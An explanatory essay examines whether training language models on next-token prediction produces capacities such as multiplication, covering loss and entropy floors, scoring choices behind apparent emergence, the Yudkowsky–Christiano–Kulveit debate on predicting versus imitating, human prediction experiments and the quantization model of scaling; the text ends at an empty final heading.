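# Does training on a task that requires a capacity produce that capacity? The case of next-token prediction

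## What does it mean for a task to require a capacity?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained on next-token prediction. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and it repeats this over a very large body of text. The passages include worked sums, physics problems and letters whose authors are hiding something, so predicting them well can take arithmetic, physics or a grasp of what a writer is thinking. Whether the training therefore produces these capacities is disputed. Optimists argue that near-perfect prediction is impossible without them, while sceptics answer that very good prediction is possible without them. Much of the disagreement depends on the word "requires", which covers several claims, some of which may be true even if others are false.

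### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of one, and each model works from a fixed list of them. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a list of 100,278 tokens, and its tokens average 4.79 characters on web text (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). Given the preceding text, called the context, the model outputs for each token on the list a probability that it comes next, and these probabilities add up to one.

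Training then compares the output with the token that came next in the real text. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and the loss is the average penalty:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives that token based on all earlier tokens. A probability of 1/8 on the true token gives a loss of 3 bits, because 1/8 is 2 to the power of −3. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a measured loss of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token, the same as that of a model that always gives the true token a probability of about 1/13.

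A procedure called an optimiser lowers the loss through a long series of small changes to the model's numerical weights. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and a model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, even where it would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, there is no true continuation to use, so the program picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) complain that both critics and defenders of next-token prediction confuse these two modes. They also set out the standard defence. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token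 probabilities, so for any distribution of texts, however clever the texts, some next-token predictor matches it exactly. This answers the objection that working one token at a time rules out planning or calculation, but it leaves open whether training finds such a predictor.

Pretraining is also a case of behaviour cloning, the form of imitation learning in which a system learns from recorded examples to predict what a demonstrator did next. In pretraining, the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, and their actions are the tokens. Roboticists use the same method with recordings of human drivers or operators.

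None of this describes what happens inside the finished model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the training task to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they add numbers. The comparison is fair but limited. It shows that "it only predicts tokens" is not an argument for or against a model's ability to multiply.

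### Why loss never reaches zero

Context seldom settles what comes next. After "She opened the door and saw", many continuations are reasonable and no predictor can know which one the author chose. The expected loss therefore splits into two parts:

loss = entropy floor + excess

The entropy floor is the loss of an ideal predictor, which gives each token its true probability in context. Training can reduce only the model's excess loss above this floor, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the ideal ones (in information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

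*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a given word does not show how much of that loss was unavoidable. Researchers estimate this unavoidable part, the floor, by fitting curves to the losses of many models of different sizes. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web text of August 2026, a little under half a bit per character of plain English, and allow a range from 0.260 to 0.334. That range is wide enough to leave considerable uncertainty about how much is left to learn.

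The floor also depends on how much context the predictor gets, since extra context can lower the uncertainty but never raise it. Claude Shannon had people guess texts letter by letter and took his results to suggest that the benefit runs out after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues found that modern models' loss on web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters. The loss on poems seemed to level off, at a higher value.

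*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) concludes that if a job requires a loss below the floor, no amount of scaling will achieve it. A capacity can lower the loss only where the context contains information that the model has not yet extracted.

### A requirement needs a score

From here on, a task means a distribution of data together with a way to score performance on it. One example is predicting the text of web pages, scored by loss. Another is solving randomly drawn three-digit multiplication problems, scored by the share of answers with every digit correct. A task requires a capacity if no system without that capacity can reach a stated score, so the claim that a task requires a capacity has no definite meaning unless it specifies the score.

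In 347 × 682 = 236,654, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two factors: 7 × 2 is 14, so the answer ends in 4. The first digit is nearly as easy to guess, because a number in the three hundreds times one in the six hundreds lies between 180,000 and 280,000, so the answer starts with 1 or 2. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calculated which digits of a product a system could guess from a few digits of the input, then confirmed that language models pick up these patterns. A system that knows the single-digit times table and can estimate the size of a product will score well above chance if each digit is scored separately, but it will almost always fail if only perfect answers count, because the middle digits depend on many partial products and the carries between them.

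*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses a simple formula that shows how much the choice of score matters. If each token of an answer is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that all n tokens are right is about pⁿ. For a six-digit answer with one token per digit, 50% accuracy per digit gives under 2% of answers entirely right, 90% gives 53%, and 99% gives 94%. Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 outputs on two-digit multiplication in two ways. Larger models seemed to gain the skill suddenly when scored by exact match, but the improvement was smooth when the score gave credit for each correct token.

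Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the sudden jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that the lenient score hardly measures arithmetic, because it counts an answer of 2,724 as only one token wrong when the right answer is 9,724, a difference of 7,000. The objection is sound if the question is whether a model can add. It does not refute the formula, although errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues themselves acknowledge. A model can improve smoothly on the lenient score while jumping on the strict one, and only the strict score requires it to carry.

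Even a perfect score establishes only how a system behaves. A system could multiply three-digit numbers correctly without calculating anything, by looking up each product in a table with 810,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of the 900 three-digit numbers. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the system would need some kind of procedure instead. Whether models in practice learn procedures or shortcuts is an empirical question.

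The last choice is what counts as having the capacity. Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that people evaluate models' capabilities without having examined what it means to say that a model is able to do something. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a workable convention: a model has a capability if its probability of success exceeds a stated threshold and lacks it if that probability is practically zero, though many interesting cases lie in between.

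### Four questions in one inference

"Predicting text well requires multiplication, so a system trained to predict text will learn to multiply." The sentence sounds like one step. It contains four questions:

1. Does low loss require the capacity?
2. Does having the capacity lower the loss noticeably from where the model now stands?
3. Can this architecture, with these data and this optimiser, find it?
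4. Does the finished model use it when someone asks?

Suppose a web page contains "347 × 682 =" and then the answer. Apart from misprints and the placing of commas, the context fixes every digit, so the floor on loss there is close to zero, and a predictor that cannot supply the product stays above it. The writer may have used a calculator, which the predictor does not have. This is one reason for the claim that predicting text is harder than writing it. Reaching the floor therefore requires three-digit multiplication, but a model could get all such products wrong and still have an average loss only slightly above the floor.

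The reduction in average loss from learning three-digit multiplication depends on how often such products occur in the text. If, for illustration, one token in ten million belonged to a three-digit product and lacking the skill added 5 bits to the loss on each of those tokens, acquiring it would lower the average loss by half a millionth of a bit, out of about 3.7 bits. A model that still makes mistakes with common grammar can reduce its loss far more by correcting those.

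Whether training can produce the skill depends partly on the architecture. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through the same fixed number of layers, whether it is the word "the" or the hardest digit of a product. If the text gives only the answer, the model has to compute the first digit within those layers. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that handled the single-digit products and the zeros in 983 × 43 but then had to add the partial results in one step. It answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The paper attributes the error to the lack of layers, which is plausible, though an error trace alone cannot prove it.

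In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on four-digit by four-digit problems with only the answers shown, and it got fewer than 1% right. The same architecture reached 100% when training began with the working written out and removed it bit by bit. Two layers were therefore enough for the solution, but ordinary training did not find it. A twelve-layer model trained only on answers did no better, although the paper also cites a two-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned to 95%. All these models trained on little besides multiplication problems, which are much rarer in web text.

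In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that ChatGPT solved 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems and GPT-4 solved 59%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that by July 2026 most models solved over 90% of three-digit problems without written working, but five-digit problems were still too hard for frontier models to solve this way.

Chain of thought, or written working, lets a model do more sequential steps than its fixed number of layers allows in a single pass. To multiply 347 by 682, the model writes 347 × 600 = 208,200, then 347 × 80 = 27,760, then 347 × 2 = 694, and adds the results. Each intermediate result becomes part of the context, and the model runs through all its layers again for each new token.

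A model can have a capacity without using it. A base model continues whatever text it is given, whether or not that text is a question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the base model GPT-3 solved 19.8% of two-digit multiplications when given only the problem, 27.4% with one solved example in the prompt, and 29.2% with several. The weights were the same each time, so the lowest score understates what the model could do, and the highest may too. Predicting text well can even require wrong answers. If the text is a pupil's failed homework, a model lowers its loss by predicting more mistakes.

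### Why a chatbot is poor evidence about pretraining

After pretraining, developers also train the models that people use today with reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces an answer, a program or a person scores it, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, the behaviour that RL strengthens doesn't have to appear in the training data.

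*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication problems, some with the school method worked out step by step and the rest with only the answer. When 10% or 25% of the examples included the steps, accuracy stayed near zero throughout next-token training if the model always chose its most probable token. RL then raised accuracy to 100%. Because the next-token data included worked examples from the start, it would not be quite right to conclude from a test before RL that next-token prediction had taught nothing, or from a test of the final model that it had taught multiplication.

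Written reasoning adds to the difficulty. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out rather than to what they can do in a single pass. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be calling a calculator. Even with written reasoning and the calculator switched off, as they were for the 2026 figure of over 90% on three-digit problems, the weights still reflect RL, so finding out what pretraining alone produced requires testing the base model.

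## Is predicting human text harder than writing it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues against the view that a model trained to predict text can never become cleverer than the people who wrote most of it. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled hearing this view from skilled Google engineers, who reasoned that the internet is at human level, so even a huge network must level off there. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, uses "GPT", OpenAI's name for its language models, to mean language models in general.

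His argument depends on a difference between writing and predicting. A writer can produce any of the many texts that somebody might have written, but a predictor has to give high probability to the words that a particular writer chose. A comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compares the two tasks to simulating and predicting a coin toss. A simulated coin only has to land heads half the time, which is far easier to achieve than correctly forecasting how a real coin will land.

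### Texts that give the answer first

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author picks 83 and 97, multiplies them and writes 8,051 first. A predictor reading from left to right sees 8,051 and has to factor it to predict 83. This takes only a couple of dozen trial divisions. If the primes have 300 digits each, the author's computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let today's computers factor the product within a lifetime.

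The difficulty depends on the order of the numbers. Suppose the author picks two of the 1,061 four-digit primes at random and writes them down with their product. The choice contains about 20 bits of information. If the primes come first, an ideal predictor loses about 10 bits on each and nothing on the product, and it only needs to multiply. If the product comes first, an ideal predictor loses about 19 bits on the product, 1 bit on which factor the author wrote first, and nothing on the other factor. The total is the same because the entropy floor doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to work out what the context determines, but reaching that floor now requires factoring. A predictor that cannot factor, and treats all four-digit primes as equally likely, loses about 10 bits on the first factor instead of 1.

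Yudkowsky's other example of this kind uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length, called a hash. Computing the hash is quick, but cryptographers design these functions so that the only practical way to recover the text is to try one candidate after another. Someone can post a list of hashes, each followed by its original text, just by hashing texts they already have, but predicting the list perfectly requires working out each text from its hash.

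Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces samples and a second classifies samples as real or generated. A GAN could easily fake a line of the list by choosing a phrase, computing its hash, and outputting the hash followed by the phrase. A comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains why next-token training does not teach a model to do this. A model that chose a phrase in advance would put its probability on the characters of that phrase's hash, but the real page almost always continues with a different hash. The characters of an unknown hash look random, so the model gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability evenly over the possible characters. When it generates text, it therefore produces a meaningless hash followed by an unrelated phrase. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at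 OpenAI, added the correction that a GAN faces an even harder task than a next-token predictor if it has to complete a given text instead of inventing its own.

The order of a text can also matter without a cipher. Another commenter, titotal, imagined a future GPT trained only on chess games between humans. He argued that it would learn to play human chess and that the chess engine Stockfish would crush it. Tom Shlomi replied that this would be right if texts always followed the order of events, but a record of a game often names the winner before listing the moves. A predictor that has read "White wins" should expect better moves from White. Suppose players choose move A 60% of the time and win half of those games, and choose move B 40% of the time and win three quarters of them. Each move accounts for half of the wins, so the predictor should raise the probability of B from 40% to 50%,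 which requires knowing which moves tend to win. Shlomi concluded that a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play this way. The shift in this example is modest, and titotal answered that the model would still be matching patterns in human games, which Stockfish does not depend on.

### Writing down what happened

Much text records events that its writers could not have foreseen. Yudkowsky's examples include news stories and the results sections of scientific papers. The scientists ran an experiment and wrote down the outcome, whereas a predictor has to work it out from the introduction and methods. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a shorter post with the same conclusion, says that if people could do this, they would not have needed the experiment.

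The same comment adds that zero loss on records of share prices would take an extreme level of capability. That example is weaker than the one about prime factors, because a product fully determines its prime factors. If a price moves because of news that no earlier text contains, the entropy floor is high at that point. Results sections lie in between, since a good enough theory would predict the results of some experiments from their design, while others depend on facts that nobody had yet recorded.

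*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument with an example from astronomy. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night, and Johannes Kepler later used his data to discover that they move in ellipses. In the example, an AI trained only on texts from before 1602 has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. The better it predicts where Mars will be, and when Mars will seem to move backwards across the sky, the lower its loss. Training would therefore strengthen whatever parts of the AI worked out how planets move, even though Brahe never found the laws himself.

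How much astronomy the AI would need depends on how precise its predictions have to be. Kepler gave up a circular orbit for Mars because it missed some of Brahe's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. If Brahe had recorded positions only to the nearest degree, a circle would have fit them almost as well. Even at full precision, an elaborate enough set of circles could match the journal without any law of gravitation. The supplement presents the example as fanciful and claims only that nothing in principle prevents a system trained to predict humans from surpassing them. One of its notes mentions studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

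*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, retells the argument using an example about doctors, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. The doctors write case histories of a new disease they do not understand. In one, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". The post argues that a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease to keep getting more accurate, while the doctors only had to write down what they saw.

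Yudkowsky credits the general idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests imagining that the entire universe wrote the internet and that people are only the part that touches the keyboard. If someone posts many games between two copies of Stockfish, a model lowers its loss by learning to play as well as Stockfish, no matter how well the person who posted them plays. The post claims only that human authorship of the text does not rule this out, not that a language model could learn to play that well.

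If two processes would produce the same text, a predictor gains nothing by telling them apart. Training therefore rewards knowledge of the world only where that knowledge changes the probabilities of the words.

### Predicting a writer's mistakes

The processes behind a text include its author's mind. People make errors when they write, and Yudkowsky stresses that a model has to predict these errors, which is different from being prone to them. He compares the model to an actress playing someone she knows very well. She guesses which mistakes that person would make and makes them on stage, but she need not be as error-prone herself.

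Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote the most detailed criticism of the post, which divides errors into systematic and random ones. A systematic error is often easiest to predict by copying the process that causes it. For example, a pupil who forgets to carry might write 47 + 38 = 75. A predictor can get 75 by adding each column without carrying, so it needs to recognise the habit but does not need to be better at arithmetic than the pupil. Predicting a random error would require absurdly detailed knowledge of the person.

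In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, someone asked to invent words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a hypothetical mind that has read the person's entire social media history gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. The speaker could have said anything, but the mind has to work out what the speaker was thinking. Yudkowsky says explicitly that GPTs are not at this level. Kulveit finds the example misleading because a mind with limited resources would be unlikely to use them to model lists of random words in detail. He also argues that a mind that succeeded would be so far beyond even superintelligence that intuitions about it are of little use.

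People may also spend hours or days on a text, while a model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle, which a person can take an hour to write but a model has to predict without preparation. Commenters pointed out that some people improvise rap battles too. His point still holds for polished prose and computer code, which result from drafts and tests that the reader never sees.

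### What the examples establish

A system exactly as capable as the people who wrote the text would still have excess loss on the factors, Brahe's next entry and the Stockfish games. A more capable system could have less, so the training objective still rewards improvement beyond human level, and the Google engineers' argument fails. Kulveit, one of the critics, agrees that the task's difficulty is unlimited in the limit.

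This conclusion leaves open whether any real model will go beyond human level. Yudkowsky writes that GPT obviously won't succeed with large primes. A sceptic in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that current architectures, at a realistic size and with the data available, could come close to perfect prediction, and so thought the power of a near-perfect predictor was irrelevant. A defender answered that Yudkowsky was replying to people who said that "merely imitating" human text made superhuman ability impossible, not forecasting near-perfect predictors. The defender is right about the post's purpose, but the sceptic's complaint applies to anyone who treats the post as a forecast.

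### Is the task harder than being human?

Towards the end of the post, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim, which he calls "naked mathematical truth", that the task GPTs are trained on is "harder than being an actual human". He infers from the task being both different and harder that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking like humans.

Christiano agreed that GPTs probably think in ways very unlike humans and would become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he doubted that the comparison was fully meaningful. This was partly because a predictor can keep improving almost indefinitely and GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit, so one could infer little about GPT-4 from the difficulty of perfect prediction. He also applied Yudkowsky's standard to humans. If evolution is training people for reproductive success, then near-perfect reproductive success is probably harder than near-perfect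 text prediction. At the levels actually reached, matching GPT-4's loss at predicting text is probably much easier than matching humans' reproductive success.

When another commenter asked why a task's difficulty should not matter when performance is far from optimal, Christiano answered with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in a sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a policy that picks its moves at random wins a third of the time. So if training produces a policy that wins 33% of its games, we can't infer anything interesting about that policy from the difficulty of perfect play.

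If the opponent in Christiano's game played rock half the time, a player who always chose paper would win half the games without knowing any cryptography. A rising score may therefore come entirely from the easy part of a task, as it can with the first and last digits of a product. Unlike the game, text prediction has many levels of difficulty between the trivial and the impossible, which makes steady progress more plausible. But the hardest item on the list is not evidence of what a model far from the limit can do, just as the use of RSA in the game is not evidence that the player who always chooses paper understands cryptography.

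Kulveit's objection goes further, because he thinks the comparison with humans is wrong. He writes that the human brain, among other things, minimises its errors in predicting sensory signals. Without limits on resources, this task is as general and as hard as predicting the internet, since either would eventually require understanding everything that can be understood in the observable universe. He mentions a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that announced the Higgs boson. To do that work, the friend's brain had to model how enormous numbers of particle collisions would look after detectors and computers had processed them.

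If both tasks are unlimited, their difficulty cannot explain how humans and GPTs differ. Kulveit notes that the difficulty of predicting winning lottery numbers tells us very little about the people who try. He points instead to the data that humans and GPTs each have to predict, their architectures and the limits on their resources. Neither is trying to predict as well as unlimited resources would allow. Both have to divide limited computation among many possible improvements, which he calls a problem of cognitive economy. Such limits might lead a model to think much as a human would, or to reach the same words in a very inhuman way.

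Yudkowsky replied that his claim was that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was answering the argument that training an AI to imitate human text cannot make it smarter than the people who wrote it, because imitating humans would never require abilities that humans lack. He had not meant that the tasks humans evolved for would be easier than GPT's if both were done perfectly, and he agreed that this would be false.

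The answer in the thread was that this still compares a task with a level of ability. A fair comparison has to set a standard for each task. Humans and GPT-4 can each do their own task at their own level, but each would fail at the other's task at the other's level. Neither failure shows which is smarter. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no human can memorise, but this does not make the phone more intelligent.

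In another reply, someone offered a million dollars for a proof within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The task is very hard and the reward is high, but receiving the offer makes nobody smarter. The person challenged joked that he had at least predicted his own sensory input quite well during those five minutes, because he was sitting in a quiet room, and that closing his eyes made it even easier. People can make their surroundings more predictable in this way, but a model in pretraining has no influence over which text comes next.

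The dispute resumed in late 2024, when LessWrong users reviewed the forum's posts from the previous year. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said Yudkowsky defended a modest claim, that human ability is not enough for GPT's task, but advertised a bolder one, that the task is harder than being human. This reviewer preferred the post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, and thought the question had little practical importance by then because developers were adding synthetic data and further training to next-token prediction. Another reviewer complained that readers had rewarded the post for its famous author and correct conclusion, although a step in its argument was invalid. A defender replied that Yudkowsky was only describing the direction in which training pushes a model that is already about as capable as a human. The critic accepted that claim but still read the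 disputed sentence as a mathematical comparison of two tasks.

Someone else suggested a plainer reading, that the task is harder than being human because it leaves room for improvement beyond what humans can do. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. In this sense his claim is true but much weaker than it seems, because the same holds for nearly every task, including chess and computing the digits of pi. A short program can compute more digits of pi than any human could, but that is no reason to think it is a superhuman mind.

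The plainer reading also weakens Yudkowsky's further inference about how GPTs think. The reviewer who accused him of overclaiming rightly noted that this inference depends on whether the two tasks differ, not on which is harder. Even if they do differ, systems with different tasks may still find similar solutions. Christiano raised the related question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people would write, or does that thinking by predicting what they would write. Measuring the loss cannot settle this.

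### How well people predict text

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had already measured how well people predict the next token in their 2022 paper, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. An earlier comparison had put humans ahead, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so a perplexity of 12 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 12 equally likely options. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the human figure because it was extrapolated far beyond a curve fitted to much weaker models.

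In the first experiment, 60 people played a guessing game with passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Players guessed the next token, saw the right answer and then guessed the one after it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, also beat every player. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took them roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

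Part of the gap came from the format, since people don't normally read in tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, but they could not tell how much of the change was due to easier tokens and how much to the selection itself.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not to give a single best guess, so the second experiment tried to estimate people's loss. Nobody can state a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants judged pairs. They saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). They then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. These answers show how likely a person finds one token relative to another, and the probability of the true token can be calculated from these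 ratios. If only two other tokens were possible and a person found each half as likely as the true one, the true token would have a probability of 1/(1 + ½ + ½), or 50%.

The participants made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated perplexity was worse than GPT-2 small's. This estimate is rough, and it is weaker evidence than the guessing game results. It rests on only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring rules confusing, and the test underestimates how well people predict words if they are bad at stating probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge these problems and conclude only that human perplexity is high.

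At the time, people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, so the experiments support Yudkowsky's distinction between writing and predicting. The paper gives a similar explanation, that a coherent writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and use clues that don't affect whether a text makes sense. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the models may have predicted better than people partly because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that doing so does not show that they can plan.

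The same result is a reason not to read much into the phrase "harder than being an actual human". A model too weak to write a good essay was already better than people at next-token prediction. This was possible because the average loss weights every token equally, including the many that take no thought. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A reader cares whether the model can name the country, but the loss gives the same weight to predicting "capital" after "the". A model can get a better average than people through thousands of small advantages in word frequency and style, without matching them on the few tokens that take reasoning.

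### Evolution and the brain as precedents

The examples of primes and planets show what perfect prediction would require, but not that training on a simple objective ever produces rich abilities in practice. Defenders of the argument turn to biology for evidence of that. Astral Codex Ten adds a second level to its comparison with evolution. The human genome is too small to contain everything a person needs to know, such as the vocabulary of a native language, so evolution gave people ways to learn from experience. According to the theory of predictive coding, the most powerful of these is prediction, in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong.

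On this account, someone who meets a tiger can best predict what happens next by knowing that tigers pounce, and a child learns to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The blog calls the example of the child an oversimplification, and it describes predictive coding as increasingly accepted among neuroscientists rather than settled. Even if the theory is correct, children also act, ask questions and receive rewards, so we cannot credit all their abilities to prediction.

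The comparison shows that a process with a simple criterion can produce abilities that are not part of the criterion. It gives much less reason to expect any particular ability. Bacteria and oak trees were also selected for reproduction, and they thrive without arithmetic. If predictive coding is right, a mouse's brain also learns by predicting its senses, but mice cannot work out the laws of planetary motion as Kepler did. The difference must then lie in their brains and in what they had to learn from, which is Kulveit's point about architecture, data and resources. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that people should worry about how fast the models grow rather than how difficult their task is, since human brains do not multiply in size every few months.

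## How much does a rare capacity improve prediction?

Even where perfect prediction would require a capacity, training rewards it only as far as it lowers the average loss. That gain is the product of two numbers:

gain = share of tokens on which the capacity matters × bits saved on each of them

Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and each time it raises the probability of the right token from 1/32 to 1/2. That lowers the loss on that token by 4 bits, but the average loss by only 0.000004 bits. A habit that matters for one token in 50, such as a slightly better sense of where commas go, might raise the probability only from 50% to about 54%. That lowers the loss on each such token by about 0.1 bits and the average loss by 0.002 bits, 500 times as much.

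A capacity's share of the training data has to include every token it helps to predict. Arithmetic helps with invoices, league tables and the ages in obituaries as well as with sums, so counting multiplication signs would underestimate its value. Even a skill that helps with only one token in a million has 3 million examples in a training run of 3 trillion tokens. The small overall gain in prediction means only that these examples compete with many others that lower the loss more.

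This competition affects the order of learning. The optimiser processes the text in batches. In a batch of a million tokens, about 20,000 involve the comma habit and one involves the rare skill. Other things being equal, the common habits improve first, and the rare skill improves once there are no larger gains left to make.

Model size also matters. A network that can hold only a limited number of skills reaches its lowest loss by holding those that save the most bits per weight. If a multiplication procedure needs ten times as many weights as another skill, it has to save ten times as many bits to be equally worth holding. A small model may therefore lack a skill that its architecture could easily support. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to 100% accuracy on four-digit multiplication, but that model had almost nothing else to learn.

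### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of reasoning into a theory. The theory was meant to explain how average loss can fall smoothly as models grow, following a power law, even though particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly.

The theory assumes that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. Models learn these units in order of how much they reduce the loss. The theory also assumes that the frequencies of use follow a power law, so that the k-th most used unit matters on a share of tokens

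pₖ ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive number. In the simplest version, every unit saves the same number of bits per use and no token depends on more than one unit. A model that has learned the first n units then has excess loss only on tokens that need one of the others, and adding up their frequencies gives

excess loss ∝ Σ 1 / k^(α+1), summed over all k > n, ≈ 1 / (α · n^α)

The excess loss falls as a power law in the number of units learned, with exponent α. If α were 1, going from 10 units to 100 would cut the excess loss to about a tenth. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of only 0.083 for language models, which means that learning ten times as many units removes about 17% of the excess. On this theory, most of what remains to be learned is a very large number of units that are each rarely useful.

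The theory assumes that every unit takes up the same number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many units. Each unit also takes a minimum number of examples to learn. With α at 0.083, a unit ten times further down the list is about 12 times rarer, so reaching it takes about 12 times as much text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one formula, in which repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. The benefit of a larger model therefore depends on how much unique text there is.

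Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks, each of which was to compute the parity of three particular bits in a 100-bit string. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came roughly in order from the most to the least frequent subtask, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly along a power law. Because the researchers built the data to satisfy their assumptions, the experiment shows only that the mechanism can work.

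Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens of text. The losses of the six smaller models followed a power law, but the largest model's loss did not fit it. Most tokens had a loss close to zero, and the average came mainly from a minority with losses of 5 to 10 bits. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at a particular model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one unit, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens of the second kind each depend on several units, but concede that treating learning as gradual could be simpler. Some of the abrupt drops may also be noise, because there was only one training run per size.

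"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" estimates how often models use each quantum, or discrete piece of knowledge or skill. It takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and groups them by gradient, meaning the change in the weights that would improve each prediction. Tokens with similar gradients presumably rely on the same mechanism. Many groups made sense to a human reader, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the groups correspond to quanta, a plot of group size against rank, on logarithmic scales, should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but the test is weak, because slopes between −1.04 and −1.44 would mean that learning ten times as many quanta removes anywhere from 9% to 64% of the excess loss.

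Later work has mostly questioned the order of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with further training steps. It proposes an alternative "domino" model, in which skills are learned in sequence, but does not claim that this model fully describes scaling either. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys earlier research and reports that language models learn component tasks before the tasks composed of them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A rare skill composed of common parts may therefore be learned earlier than its frequency would suggest.

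### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

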